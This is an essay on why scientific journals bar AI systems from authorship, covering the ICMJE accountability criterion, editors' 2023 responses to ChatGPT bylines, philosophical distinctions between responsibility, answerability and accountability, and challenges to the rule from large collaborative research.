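# Why Accountability Rules Bar AI Systems from Authorship, and What Follows for AI Agents

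## The authorship rules and how they came to exclude AI

Scientific and scholarly journals do not accept artificial intelligence (AI) systems as authors. They say that an author must be able to answer for a published paper, and that an AI system cannot. Editors adopted this rule in early 2023, after a handful of papers listed the chatbot ChatGPT as an author. The rule has since become standard in medicine and common in other fields.

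At that time AI systems mostly helped researchers with their prose. Many now work as AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. An agent can do much of a study, from the analysis to the write-up, and the people who submit the paper may have done little of what journals normally expect of an author. The rule bars the agent from being listed as an author but does not settle who should be listed instead.

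### Bylines and the bodies behind the rules

A byline is the list of authors under a paper's title. Universities and funders look at it when they hire, promote and award grants, so being on it matters a good deal to researchers. Readers and editors also use it to find out whom to contact when something in the paper looks wrong.

Two bodies have done much to define what authorship of a paper means. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors whose member journals include *The Lancet*, has published common rules for medical manuscripts since 1979. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals and publishers on conduct, such as how to handle plagiarism or authorship disputes. Neither has legal power over a journal. Their rules take effect when a journal or its publisher includes them in its instructions to authors, and an editor can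 then reject a paper that breaks them. Other bodies also borrow from these rules. For example, the Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* adapts and broadens the ICMJE's definition of authorship.

### The four criteria

The most widely used test of authorship is the one in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. It has four parts:

1. The author made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
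2. The author drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. The author gave final approval to the version for publication.
4. The author agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of it receive a proper investigation and an answer.

An author must meet all four criteria. Someone who designed the study and analysed the data but never approved the final text is not an author, and neither is a professional writer who drafted every paragraph but had no part in the research. The committee says such people should be credited in the acknowledgements. Everyone who meets all four criteria should be listed as an author. A research group may not exclude a colleague by never showing them the draft, because anyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to meet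 the second and third.

The first criterion requires a contribution to the research itself. Work on the design or the data alone can be enough, but raising money or general supervision of the group is not. In 2013 the second criterion required drafting the work or "revising it critically". The committee has since changed "revising" to "reviewing", so a person can apparently meet it by reading a draft closely without rewriting any of it. The third requires each author to approve the final version.

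The fourth concerns the paper after publication. An author need not have done every part of the study, but should know which colleague is responsible for each part and have confidence in the integrity of their work.

The first two criteria alone would not be much of an obstacle to an AI system, because both describe work, and software can analyse data and draft text. The third and fourth describe acts of approval and commitment. The editors base their case against AI authors on these two, especially the fourth.

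That criterion is also the newest. The committee added it in August 2013 because, as ICMJE (2013) explains, authors facing inquiries about scientific misconduct had been replying, in effect, "I didn't participate in that part of the study", and telling investigators to ask someone else. The new criterion rules out that reply by making every author answerable for problems anywhere in the paper, including in parts that a colleague wrote. In the committee's example, a clinician who helped to design a study and looked after its patients may have to rely on colleagues for the statistics, but must agree, as a condition of authorship, to see that any questions about the analysis are resolved. *New authorship criterion* (2013), a notice from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), records that *The Lancet* fully supported the change.

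In 2013 the committee was dealing with people who could answer for a paper but preferred not to, and nothing in its announcement concerns machines. Ten years later, editors applied the same criterion to AI systems, which in their view could not answer for a paper.

### ChatGPT on the byline

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 December the journal *Nurse Education in Practice* put online O'Connor's *Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education* (2022), an editorial that listed Siobhan O'Connor, of the University of Manchester, and ChatGPT as authors. A 2022 paper in the journal *Oncoscience*, on the drug rapamycin and Pascal's wager, listed ChatGPT as lead author and Alex Zhavoronkov as second. Both papers appear in AMA (2024), a set of slides on AI in publishing from the American Medical Association. Zarefsky's *ChatGPT shouldn't be listed as JAMA author* reports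 that by January 2023 users could find ChatGPT listed as an author on PubMed, the US government's free search engine for medical literature.

The nursing journal removed ChatGPT from the author list on 6 February 2023 with a formal correction, O'Connor's *Corrigendum* (2023), and thanked it in the acknowledgements instead. According to the text of the notice in iLovePhD's *Correction*, ChatGPT did not qualify for authorship under the journal's guide for authors or the ethics policies of its publisher, Elsevier. Elsevier's policy was that authorship brings responsibilities and tasks that only humans can take on, and O'Connor took full responsibility for the content. The program cannot have been excluded for doing too little, because the notice credits it with "a substantial contribution to the writing of the paper".

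The other early cases ended differently. The study that tested ChatGPT on the US medical licensing examination listed the program as an author in its preprint, the version posted before peer review. The version published in *PLOS Digital Health* on 9 February 2023 left it out, as AMA notes. The same slides, from December 2024, show no correction to the *Oncoscience* paper.

Editors' organisations reacted quickly. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) issued recommendations on 20 January 2023, and Zielinski, Winker and colleagues (2023) revised them on 31 May in *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts*. They assessed chatbots against the ICMJE criteria and singled out two that chatbots fail, final approval and accountability. They also objected that a chatbot cannot understand a conflict-of-interest statement, has no legal standing to sign one, and has no affiliation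 independent of its developer.

*JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, set out its position in an editorial the same month. Its editor-in-chief, Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, put the reason to Zarefsky in one line: "Only humans take responsibility for what they publish." She regarded ChatGPT as a tool like any other, which authors may use if they tell the journal so. (ChatGPT, when asked, also declined the role of author, though a chatbot's remarks about itself are poor evidence either way.)

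*Science* had the strictest policy. Its statement of 26 January, reproduced in Webster University Library's *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*, barred AI programs from authorship, banned text, figures and images made with them, and classed violations as scientific misconduct. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reports that the editors dropped the ban on text within the year, calling their first stance "very restrictive", and allowed AI-assisted writing with disclosure. Despite the article's headline, they still refused to accept AI systems as authors.

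The preprint server arXiv followed on 31 January. It reasoned that a computer program can neither take responsibility for a paper's contents nor agree to the server's terms and conditions, as UKSG (2023), a British association for librarians and publishers, reported to its members. The *Nature* journals were more guarded. Their policy, quoted in *Bibliometric Analysis of Publisher and Journal Instructions to Authors on Generative-AI* (2023), is that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria", because authorship carries accountability, which "cannot be effectively applied" to them. The word "currently" leaves room for a different answer about later systems, which few of the other statements do.

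### COPE's three grounds

COPE published its position on 13 February 2023, expressly siding with WAME and the JAMA Network. COPE (2023) gave three grounds for barring AI tools from authorship: they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work, declare whether they have conflicts of interest (financial or personal ties that might bias the work), or manage copyright and licence agreements.

These grounds are not equally strong. COPE derives the second and third from the fact that AI tools are "non-legal entities", so both depend on current law. The third is also weak because one author often handles the licence for the rest, and a paper can be published when most of its authors never deal with the publisher. (Whether an AI system could hold copyright is a separate legal matter.) The second, about conflicts of interest, is stronger because ICMJE expects each author to fill in a disclosure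 form individually. But the form is meant to inform readers of possible bias, and a human colleague could report which company built a system and who paid for its use.

The first ground would remain even if a parliament gave AI systems legal standing or somebody else did the paperwork. It is also the one that WAME, *JAMA*, arXiv and the *Nature* journals share. COPE concluded from it that the humans involved are fully responsible for the whole manuscript, including any part that an AI tool produced, and must answer for any breach of publication ethics.

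### The ICMJE's rules on AI

The ICMJE added guidance on AI in May 2023. A notice from the European Medical Writers Association (EMWA), *ICMJE Recommendations Update* (2023), summarises that update. In January 2026, the ICMJE announced a new Section V that covers the use of AI in publishing more fully (ICMJE, 2026).

The new section keeps the ban on AI authors. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* instructs authors not to list or cite an AI tool as an author. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* explains that chatbots and other AI-assisted tools "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Humans are therefore responsible for any material that involved such tools, and they should review and edit what the tools produce.

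The rules also require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI, and to describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, authors describe help with writing in the acknowledgements, and the use of AI to collect data, run analyses or make figures in the methods section. If authors hide their use of AI, the journal may need to take corrective action, and in some circumstances it may treat the concealment as misconduct. The committee also wants every journal to adopt such a policy and make its authors, reviewers and editors aware of it.

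The ban is an odd exception in the ICMJE's rules, which otherwise let the people who did the work decide who qualifies as an author. Editors are not supposed to arbitrate, and if the group cannot agree, the institution where the research took place should investigate. For AI tools, the committee has decided in advance, so a research group may not conclude that its system meets the criteria, whatever the system did.

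### How uniform the rule is

*Policies on artificial intelligence chatbots among academic publishers*, an audit of 162 scientific, technical and medical publishers as of December 2023, found chatbot policies at only 56. None of the 56 allowed a chatbot as co-author.

Many more medical journals have adopted AI policies since then. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, a survey from February 2026, found that 97 of 100 journals explicitly forbid AI authors and the other three don't address the question. Of the same 100 journals, 93 allow AI as a writing aid. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals*, a similar survey from April 2026, found that 84 of 100 journals give some guidance on AI. Of those 84, 78 forbid AI authors and six state no position. Neither survey found a journal that permits AI authors.

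Policies are less uniform in orthopaedics. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, from September 2026, covers 32 orthopaedic and general biomedical journals. Of the 29 that have a policy on AI, 22 explicitly rule out AI authors and 28 require disclosure. *Using Artificial Intelligence for Scholarly Writing* cites a study of 258 nursing journals, in which about 74% gave no instructions on AI and roughly a quarter referred authors to the publisher.

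Journals that take a position on AI authorship all take the same one, but a fair number have no written policy. The journals agree partly because their rules draw on the same sources. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*, a comparison of four publishers from May 2026, found an unqualified ban at all four and traced it to the influence of COPE, WAME, the ICMJE and the publishers' association STM. The fact that dozens of journals have the same clause is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that their editors have each thought the question through.

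The ban has also spread to fields with no tie to medical publishing. *Ethics*, a leading philosophy journal, will not consider a paper with an AI author or co-author, because authors must take "full moral and legal responsibility" for what they submit. In the discussion beneath Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, which reprints the policy, a commenter named Martin Peterson asked about a hypothetical paper whose argument is too complex for any human to grasp in full. The philosopher uses an AI tool to check the argument and names the tool as co-author for having solved the logical problem. The editor-in-chief, Douglas Portmore, confirmed that *Ethics* could not publish such a paper. Resnik and Hosseini (2024), who specialize in research ethics, also recommend in *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* that researchers describe what AI systems contributed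 but never name them as authors, inventors or copyright holders.

Price (2026), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, reports on a study by He and Bu in which 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, yet only about 0.1% of the papers that the researchers checked for a disclosure of AI use contained one. AI-assisted writing has grown at similar rates in journals with and without policies, although *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cautions that the policies' effect is hard to establish without knowing when each journal adopted its own. Editors can enforce the ban on AI authors by reading the byline, but they will find it far harder to check whether authors have been candid about how the paper was written, and a byline with only human names is no evidence that humans did most of the work.

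Recent revisions have not changed the core of the rule. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the JAMA Network's August 2026 update specified more cases for disclosure and gave reasons for the uses it prohibits, but reaffirmed that authors must be responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit. Statistics editors on a panel that same month disagreed over details, and one of their journals had no AI policy, but they shared the commitment to human accountability, according to *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026).

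### The argument in numbered form

The various statements differ in length and in their secondary reasons, but they have a common core. Purdy, in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, compared ten policies and found that every one of them excludes AI by way of its definition of an author: someone with integrity, who can take responsibility for the accuracy of the content and whom others can hold accountable for decisions made in the research and writing. The argument runs as follows:

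1. An author must be accountable for the work.
2. An AI system cannot be accountable for the work.
3. Therefore, an AI system cannot be an author.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it has to reject one of them. The first premise is a norm. Editors adopted it in its present strict form in 2013 to stop human authors from disowning parts of their own papers, and editors could amend it. The second is a claim about what AI systems can do or be. The statements of early 2023 assert it with little argument, and COPE gave it a single clause.

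Neither premise depends on how much the AI system contributed, so the argument applies equally to a chatbot that tidied a few paragraphs and to an AI agent that designed the study, ran it and wrote it up. Its proponents also use "responsible", "accountable" and sometimes "liable" interchangeably. An AI system might be one of these without being another, so the strength of the second premise depends on which one an author must be.

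## What it takes to answer for a paper

*Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, a paper from March 2026, states that authors assume responsibility for the work and "hence accountability for its integrity". This inference skips several steps, because "responsible" has at least five meanings that matter here.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

Causal responsibility means having brought something about. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) gives the example of a mechanic who tells a driver that a faulty fuel pump was responsible for the car's loss of power. The mechanic is not blaming the pump, and the driver simply replaces it. People can also be responsible in only this causal sense. In another of the paper's examples, a three-year-old breaks a pottery plate in a gift shop but does not deserve moral blame,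 because a child that age cannot yet make decisions based on moral principles.

A person is morally responsible for an action if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Resnik and colleagues set three conditions for this. The person must have caused the action, must be a moral agent (a being that can have duties and act on them), and must have had a duty that bears on the action. If a child breaks a plate while a parent isn't watching, the child is not a moral agent. The parent is one, had a duty to watch the child, and helped to cause the breakage by not watching, so the parent may be to blame. But being a moral agent isn't enough for blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it would be odd to blame them.

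Answerability means that one can properly be asked for the reasons behind a piece of work and can give them. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* (Moruzzi, 2026), a paper about copyright, describes a work by the artist Andy Goldsworthy, who covered a wall in wet red earth and left it to dry into a pattern of cracks. Goldsworthy can say why he chose that earth and an indoor wall. A dry lakebed cracks in the same way, but nobody can answer such questions about it.

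A person can be morally responsible without being answerable in this sense. Suppose a statistician knowingly drops inconvenient patients from an analysis, and years later a stroke wipes out her memory of the study. She is still to blame for what she did, but she can no longer give her reasons.

Being accountable for a paper means being bound to answer to others for it, to correct its errors and to bear consequences. Someone can be answerable for the work without being accountable for it. Suppose the authors hired a consultant for a week to choose their statistical methods and thanked him in the acknowledgements. He may know every reason behind the analysis, and a reader may fairly ask him to explain them. But he isn't accountable, because he has promised the journal nothing and has no standing to correct the paper.

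Liability is being open to legal claims or penalties. Authors who publish an honest arithmetic error are accountable for it, since they must correct it and may be embarrassed, but they will not normally be taken to court.

These notions don't form a sequence in which each requires the one before. The legal philosopher Antony Duff gives a case of liability without fault in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). Under a British pollution law, a person can be guilty of letting polluting matter into protected water even if they didn't know and could not reasonably have known. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust, but they happen. He also distinguishes answering for something from being to blame for it. If a driver hits your parked car, you may expect an explanation before you decide whether to blame them. A driver who explains that they swerved to avoid a small boy has answered for the damage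 and is not at fault.

Accountability also differs from moral responsibility in being partly a matter of convention. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* (Helgesson and Eriksson, 2017) distinguishes being responsible from being held responsible. A committee cannot settle whether someone is morally at fault by rewriting its rules, but conventions help determine whom a journal will hold to account, just as a contract can make a firm pay for damage it did not cause. Editors who say that an AI system cannot be accountable may therefore mean either that it is not the sort of thing that can be, or that existing arrangements, which people can change, do not allow it.

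### Shoemaker's three kinds, and an objection

Philosophers disagree about how many kinds of moral responsibility there are. Shoemaker (2011) argues for the three named in the title of his paper, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*.

An act or attitude is attributable to someone when it shows what they are like, so it invites judgements of character such as "cruel" or "generous". One of Shoemaker's examples is a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him to be worthless. Her caring reflects on her, but asking her to justify it would be pointless because it is not based on reasons. Answerability concerns judgement, and a person is answerable for an action when others can assess the reasons she takes to justify it. A person is accountable when others may sanction her for flouting the demands that define a relationship. Shoemaker counts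 angry reproach as a sanction, along with public shaming and worse.

He illustrates the last two with a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary despite her increasingly obvious hints that she wants something else, and she gives up on him in quiet disappointment. In the other, Martha finds proof that he has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker says she holds George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second.

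Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies that answerability is the only kind of responsibility. She changes the anniversary story so that Martha finally loses her temper and asks George why he bothers. George is the same man and bought the same flowers, so it would be strange if Martha's outburst gave him a new kind of responsibility. On this view, the affairs deserve a harsher response only because they are worse. She treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability in cases where someone has broken a specific obligation to others.

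On Smith's view, anything that truly had judgements of its own to defend could also be accountable, once it had obligations to break. Shoemaker treats accountability as a separate question. *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of his 2015 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that his three kinds of responsibility assess a person's character, judgement and regard for others, and that someone may be responsible in one way and not in another. On his view, an AI system that could defend its reasoning might still be the wrong kind of thing to sanction.

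Neither theory quite describes what an editor needs. Smith holds that people are answerable for an attitude or action if it makes sense to demand that they justify it, even if they have forgotten their reasons. By this standard the statistician who had the stroke would still be answerable, but she could not tell an editor what had happened to the patients. Accountability in Shoemaker's sense is mainly about sanctions, but an editor also needs somebody to repair the paper.

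The confusion also appears in the debate on AI authors. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, Levy (2024) suggests that when COPE says AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper, it means answerability, which he explains as being in a position to assert the paper's conclusions and stand behind them as the product of reliable methods. But he also says that the people who take responsibility are the ones who deserve the credit or blame and are legally liable. Credit, blame and legal liability are separate from answerability, and need not fall to the same person.

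*Authorship and ChatGPT* (van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, 2024) argues that naming an author tells readers three separate things: who should explain and justify the text, who deserves praise or punishment for it, and who should pay or be paid because of it. One person usually fills all three roles for a novel, but with a scientific paper, a junior researcher may be able to explain the work while the head of the laboratory takes the blame and the university pays the lawyers.

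### Two readings of the fourth criterion

The wording of the ICMJE's fourth criterion has the same problem. It begins with "agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work" and then defines this as ensuring that questions about any part of the work "are appropriately investigated and resolved". A reader who stresses the opening will think that each author vouches for the accuracy of the whole paper, while one who stresses the rest will think that each author promises only to see that questions are properly investigated and answered. A promise to have a colleague's calculations checked if anyone doubts them is much easier to keep than a promise that they are right.

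Even specialists have trouble with the sentence. Segerdahl (2018), who edits a research ethics blog at Uppsala University, could not put it into his own words. He then read an opinion piece by Gert Helgesson and Stefan Eriksson that offered three interpretations. On the vouching reading, all authors are responsible for a fraudulent paper even if they did not know about the fraud. On another, every author must help with an investigation once suspicions arise. The last adds that authors should start an investigation themselves if they suspect fraud while the research is still under way. Helgesson and Eriksson preferred the last and asked for a revision that would make it unmistakable, but the committee has kept the 2013 wording.

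The grammar favours the investigating reading. As Helgesson and Eriksson had pointed out a year earlier, the vouching reading is reasonable only if one stops at the first appearance of "the work". The editors' own account is less clear. In *The New ICMJE Recommendations*, Rosenberg, Bauchner and colleagues (2013) wrote that any problem with a paper is "by definition" each author's problem, which sounds like vouching. But they then described accountability for the whole more modestly, as knowing who did what, avoiding collaborators whose integrity or quality of work raises concerns, and helping to resolve questions, all of which an author can do without being able to check the statistics.

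The ICMJE uses stronger language about AI. It bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality, and it adds that "these responsibilities are required for authorship", which is the vouching reading. If human co-authors need only see that questions are resolved, as on the investigating reading, the committee is holding chatbots to a higher standard than people. It could still exclude chatbots on that reading, but it would have to argue that they cannot see an inquiry through.

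The choice also matters for human authors. In the committee's own example, a clinician relies on colleagues for the statistics. On the investigating reading, she needs to know which colleague ran the analysis and to insist on an answer if somebody questions it. On the vouching reading, she has guaranteed something she cannot judge. *Authorship*, an article by a network of journal editors, reports that some of the authors whose conduct prompted the criterion were unable to answer inquiries, not just unwilling. A promise may deal with refusal, but it doesn't help an author who never understood the calculations.

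Far more people could also be blamed. Helgesson and Eriksson cite a report that the eight researchers with the most retractions had more than 320 co-authors on their problematic papers. Punishing all of them might make scientists choose their collaborators more carefully, but it would be unfair to the innocent and might discourage collaboration altogether. Helgesson and Eriksson propose holding co-authors responsible for misconduct only if they took part in it, encouraged it, or knew or suspected it and failed to act.

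Levy thinks neither reading gives a sensible test of authorship. The vouching reading is too strict, because in many large collaborations nobody, not even the lead author, can check every part of the work. Under the investigating reading, someone who had nothing to do with the research could pass by arranging such checks, and a research coordinator would probably do that better than the scientists. This second objection is weaker, because a coordinator who had no part in the research would still fail the first criterion. But Levy is right that, on the investigating reading, the fourth criterion requires administrative ability but no grasp of the science.

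Other bodies have tried clearer wording, with different results. Helgesson and Eriksson report that the European academies' code of conduct makes all authors fully responsible for a publication unless it specifies otherwise, while the Council of Science Editors makes them accountable for their own parts. McNutt, Bradford and colleagues, a group that included editors from *Science* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, adapted the ICMJE's text in *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication* (2018). In their version, authors are personally accountable for their own contributions and agree to ensure that questions about any other part are investigated and resolved, with the outcome recorded in the literature. This is the investigating reading with a stronger duty for the author's own part.

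### A query two years after publication

According to Resnik and colleagues, accountability after publication includes answering questions from scientists and the public, sharing data and code, correcting the record, and responding to allegations of misconduct. When someone questions a particular result, there are six tasks: receive the query, explain the result, trace the evidence, decide whether to correct the paper, make any correction, and bear the consequences. An invented case shows that these tasks require different things.

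Four people publish a trial of a blood pressure drug. The head of the group is the corresponding author, who deals with the journal. A clinician recruited and treated the patients, a statistician planned the analysis, and a young researcher wrote the code. The paper states that the analysis includes every patient who received the drug. Its main table lists 360 treated patients, whose blood pressure fell by an average of 9.0 points, compared with 5.0 in a control group that took no tablets. Two years later, a reader downloads the deposited data and finds 400 treated patients with an average fall of 8.1. The editor writes to the authors to ask why.

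Someone has to receive the letter. The ICMJE says that the corresponding author should remain available after publication to respond to critiques and requests for data. Here the head of the group has moved to another university and her old address no longer works, but the editor has followed the committee's advice to copy in all the authors, and the clinician replies. Receiving letters requires an address that someone checks for as long as people use the paper, and enough sense to pass each letter to the right person. A university office could do this, because it doesn't require understanding the trial.

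The clinician can describe the patients but cannot explain why 40 of them are missing from the table. The statistician remembers that some patients skipped many of their tablets, and he suspects the code excluded those patients. That would explain the number, but the editor also wants to know whether leaving them out was justified. Smith illustrates the difference between explaining and justifying with the question "Why are you so short?", which can only be a request for causes, since nobody chooses their height. A record of what the computer did could supply the cause of the missing patients. Someone can justify their absence only by understanding what the trial was for and why its authors planned to count everyone.

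Memory is a poor guide after two years. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people often invent justifications for their moral attitudes after the fact, and scientists may well do the same with old decisions about data. So the statistician has to trace the evidence. The young researcher now works at a bank, but her code is still in the group's archive, and in it he finds a line that drops every patient who took less than 80% of the tablets. He runs the program with that line and gets 360 patients. He runs it without the line and gets 400. The 40 missing patients had, on average, no fall in blood pressure, which accounts for the whole discrepancy:

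(360 × 9.0 + 40 × 0) ÷ 400 = 8.1

Tracing depends on records and on permission to use them, especially when they concern patients. McNutt and colleagues therefore make the corresponding author responsible for ensuring that the original data and code remain retrievable. A competent outsider can trace what happened if the group has kept good records, but even the person who wrote the code may be unable to do so if the group has lost it.

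The authors must then decide what to do. An analysis that leaves out patients who skip their tablets can be legitimate if the paper says so, but this paper said the opposite. With all 400 patients, the drug's advantage over the control group shrinks from 4.0 points to 3.1. Before the trial, the authors had written that any advantage below 3.5 would be too small to matter to patients. They cannot just change a number in the table, because their conclusion that the drug is worth taking no longer holds. They need to understand the analysis to see this, and they need authority to act on it. The statistician understands the analysis, but he can't withdraw the conclusion by himself because the paper belongs to four people. The head of the group can speak for all of them once they agree, though she has to take his word for the analysis.

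After that, the correction is mostly clerical. Someone writes a notice, gets the other authors' approval, submits it to the journal, and adds the missing explanation to the deposited data. They again need authority, in the form of passwords and the right to sign for the group. A private apology to the reader who found the mistake would not be enough, because other readers would keep relying on the old conclusion.

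Finally, someone has to bear the consequences, and for that they must have something to lose. The head of the group may have to explain the episode when she next applies for a grant. If the young researcher added the line in good faith and forgot to mention it, she may suffer only embarrassment, but if she added it to improve the result, her former university may find her guilty of misconduct. Resnik and colleagues note that US federal rules also cover reckless conduct, so a finding does not require proof of intent. The prospect of such losses also gives authors a reason to look for mistakes before publication, while they can still fix them quietly.

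The clinician deserves no blame by Helgesson and Eriksson's test, since she didn't know of the line and had no reason to suspect it. She met the fourth criterion on the investigating reading, because she answered the editor, passed the question to the right colleague and helped get it resolved. On the vouching reading she failed it, because she had guaranteed a table that was wrong and that she had no means of checking.

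## Must every author be accountable?

The clinician in the drug trial could not check the main table, yet most researchers would say she deserved authorship. If they are right, the first premise of the argument against AI authors cannot mean that each author vouches for the whole paper. Perhaps it means something weaker, or perhaps editors should drop it. The answer depends partly on why papers name authors.

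### What a byline is for

Habgood-Coote, in *What's the Point of Authors?*, distinguishes five functions:

1. A byline allocates credit. It records whose labour produced the paper's addition to knowledge, and Habgood-Coote counts practical work as well as intellectual work.
2. It constructs a speaker. Publishing a claim resembles asserting it in conversation. People who assert something should believe it, know it to be true, keep it consistent with whatever else they say, and either defend it or take it back when someone challenges it.
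3. It enables credibility judgements. Readers who can't check the data themselves look at the names to decide how far to trust the results.
4. It supports accountability. Colleagues know whom to praise for good work and whom to censure for bad work, which gives researchers a reason to be careful.
5. It creates an intellectual marketplace. Anyone can use a discovery once it is public, so the discovery alone may not repay the effort of making it. A publication is a private reward, which researchers can turn into jobs, promotions and prizes.

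Habgood-Coote uses "accountability" narrowly here, for praise and censure, and places the duty to defend or retract a paper under the speaker function. Editors who say that authors must be accountable want authors to fulfil both functions, so their premise rests on two of the five functions and does not address who deserves the credit.

The demand that authors answer for their texts is old. Habgood-Coote traces part of the history of authorship to the Spanish Inquisition, which required books to carry their authors' names so that it could censor heretics more easily. Another part goes back to English disputes over literary property in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Moruzzi cites the philosopher Michel Foucault's similar claim that texts acquired real authors when authors could be punished. Authors' names may therefore have been used to identify whom to punish before they were used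 to identify whom to pay.

The functions can pick out different people. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of large tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. He employed political refugees and unemployed hairdressers, who worked by repeated addition and subtraction, which according to Prony was all the mathematics they knew. They did much of the labour, so if the purpose of a byline is to allocate credit, their names belong on it. But the philosophers Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg, quoted by Habgood-Coote, hold that only Prony, perhaps with the mathematicians who helped him plan the work, could be an author. Only they could vouch for the tables, defend them against a challenge and revise them if necessary. A hairdresser could have confirmed that he had added two numbers correctly, but not that the calculation required that sum.

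In another of Habgood-Coote's cases, a large team spends years gathering data, and one member then uses the data to support a controversial claim that many of the others think is false. Those others are left off the byline and would be glad of it. They deserve credit, because the data could not have existed without them, but they can hardly be among the people who assert the paper's claim when they don't believe it.

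Habgood-Coote concludes that no rule for choosing authors can serve all five functions, and would replace authorship with four separate roles. Even if we keep authorship, the first premise does not follow from the idea of an author alone. Editors who insist on accountability have decided that answering for the paper matters more than credit for the work when the functions conflict, and they need a reason for that decision.

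### Why someone has to answer

The best reason is that papers affect people who never read them. Resnik and colleagues point out that when data prove irreproducible, an analysis is flawed, or an image looks fabricated, someone must be responsible, morally and often legally. A regulator might approve a medical product because of unreliable data. Suppose the blood pressure trial had persuaded doctors to move thousands of patients to a drug that barely works. Telling those patients that a line of code was at fault would not be enough. Somebody has to withdraw the claim, and the patients can fairly ask how it came to be published.

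Accountability may also be part of what distinguishes science from other ways of passing on information. The philosopher Søren Klausen has argued that being able to hold authors to account is desirable but not essential to scientific knowledge. Bertolotti (2017), in *Science-Like Gossip, or Gossip-Like Science?*, admits that he has no argument for a strong accountability requirement, but asks how he can tell science from gossip without one. Gossip usually begins with a witness, but by the time "everybody knows" that Joe is cheating on his wife, nobody in particular is responsible for the story. In science, the people who make a claim have traditionally remained responsible for it. If one paper goes wrong because it relied on a bad result in another, the blame passes back to the people who published the bad result. Bertolotti worries that this breaks down when a paper has hundreds of authors,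 and he expected that the software might one day share the authorship too.

These are good arguments, but they support a weaker claim than the premise. They show that every paper, or perhaps every claim in a paper, needs somebody who will answer for it. It doesn't follow that every author must be such a person. Every flight needs a qualified pilot, but most of the crew cannot fly the plane. If one human author were ready to answer for everything in the paper, listing an AI system as her coauthor would leave the patients and the editor no worse off.

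Some editors have conceded a different weakness in the usual argument. In *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2023), writing on behalf of several bioethics and humanities journals, accept in principle that AI might at least eventually produce content as well as human authors can. They admit that the argument may seem to settle the matter by "sheer stipulation", because it reserves the role of author for full members of the moral community. They keep the rule because part of their journals' aim is to foster a community of persons who think responsibly about ethical and social issues in health care and biology, and "not merely to generate publishable papers".

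That is a real reason, though it has little to do with errors and corrections. It would exclude an AI system even if everything the system wrote were flawless and a human had promised to answer for it. It suits some journals better than others. A paper in a bioethics journal contributes to a conversation, and its readers may reasonably want to know that they are talking to somebody, while a doctor who looks up a drug trial mainly wants to know whether the drug works.

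Two of the people who signed that statement, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, have since applied similar reasoning to science as a whole. With Robert Pennock, they argue that nobody should call an AI agent a scientist, because science is a social activity that depends on people who share certain values and agree to abide by them. Extending this argument to bylines would take a further step, because it isn't obvious that every author must share those values. A retired engineer who has no interest in the values of science, but who builds the one instrument that makes an experiment possible and helps interpret its readings, could still be a good co-author.

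### Levy's challenge

Levy challenges the premise by looking at human authors. He notes that researchers already ask chatbots for objections to an argument and then for replies to those objections, and that in some fields a colleague who did this well would earn a place on the byline. COPE denies chatbots that place because they cannot take responsibility for the paper. Levy agrees that they cannot, but he disputes that the human authors can.

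Many authors plainly can't answer for the whole paper. On a typical scientific paper, one person or a small group can state the conclusions and defend them. The others may have done a specialised job, such as analysing the data, without much understanding of the hypothesis. Each paper would still have somebody who could answer for all of it. Levy next claims that a rapidly increasing number of important papers have no such person.

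He has in mind what Kukla, Winsberg and Huebner call radically collaborative research, in which many specialists at institutions around the world each do a part and nobody has a central view from which to put the parts together. Their examples are medical trials that run at many sites, high-energy physics and climate modelling. Prony divided the work on his tables among many people but kept the plan in his own head, so he could answer for the result. In radically collaborative research, the understanding is divided as well. An investigator at one site of a trial may have expertise that no one else in the group has and still be unable to comment usefully on the rest of the work. Some sciences also rely on models that have developed over the years in ways nobody can now reconstruct. Levy infers that nobody can answer for such a model, or for the research that depends on it.

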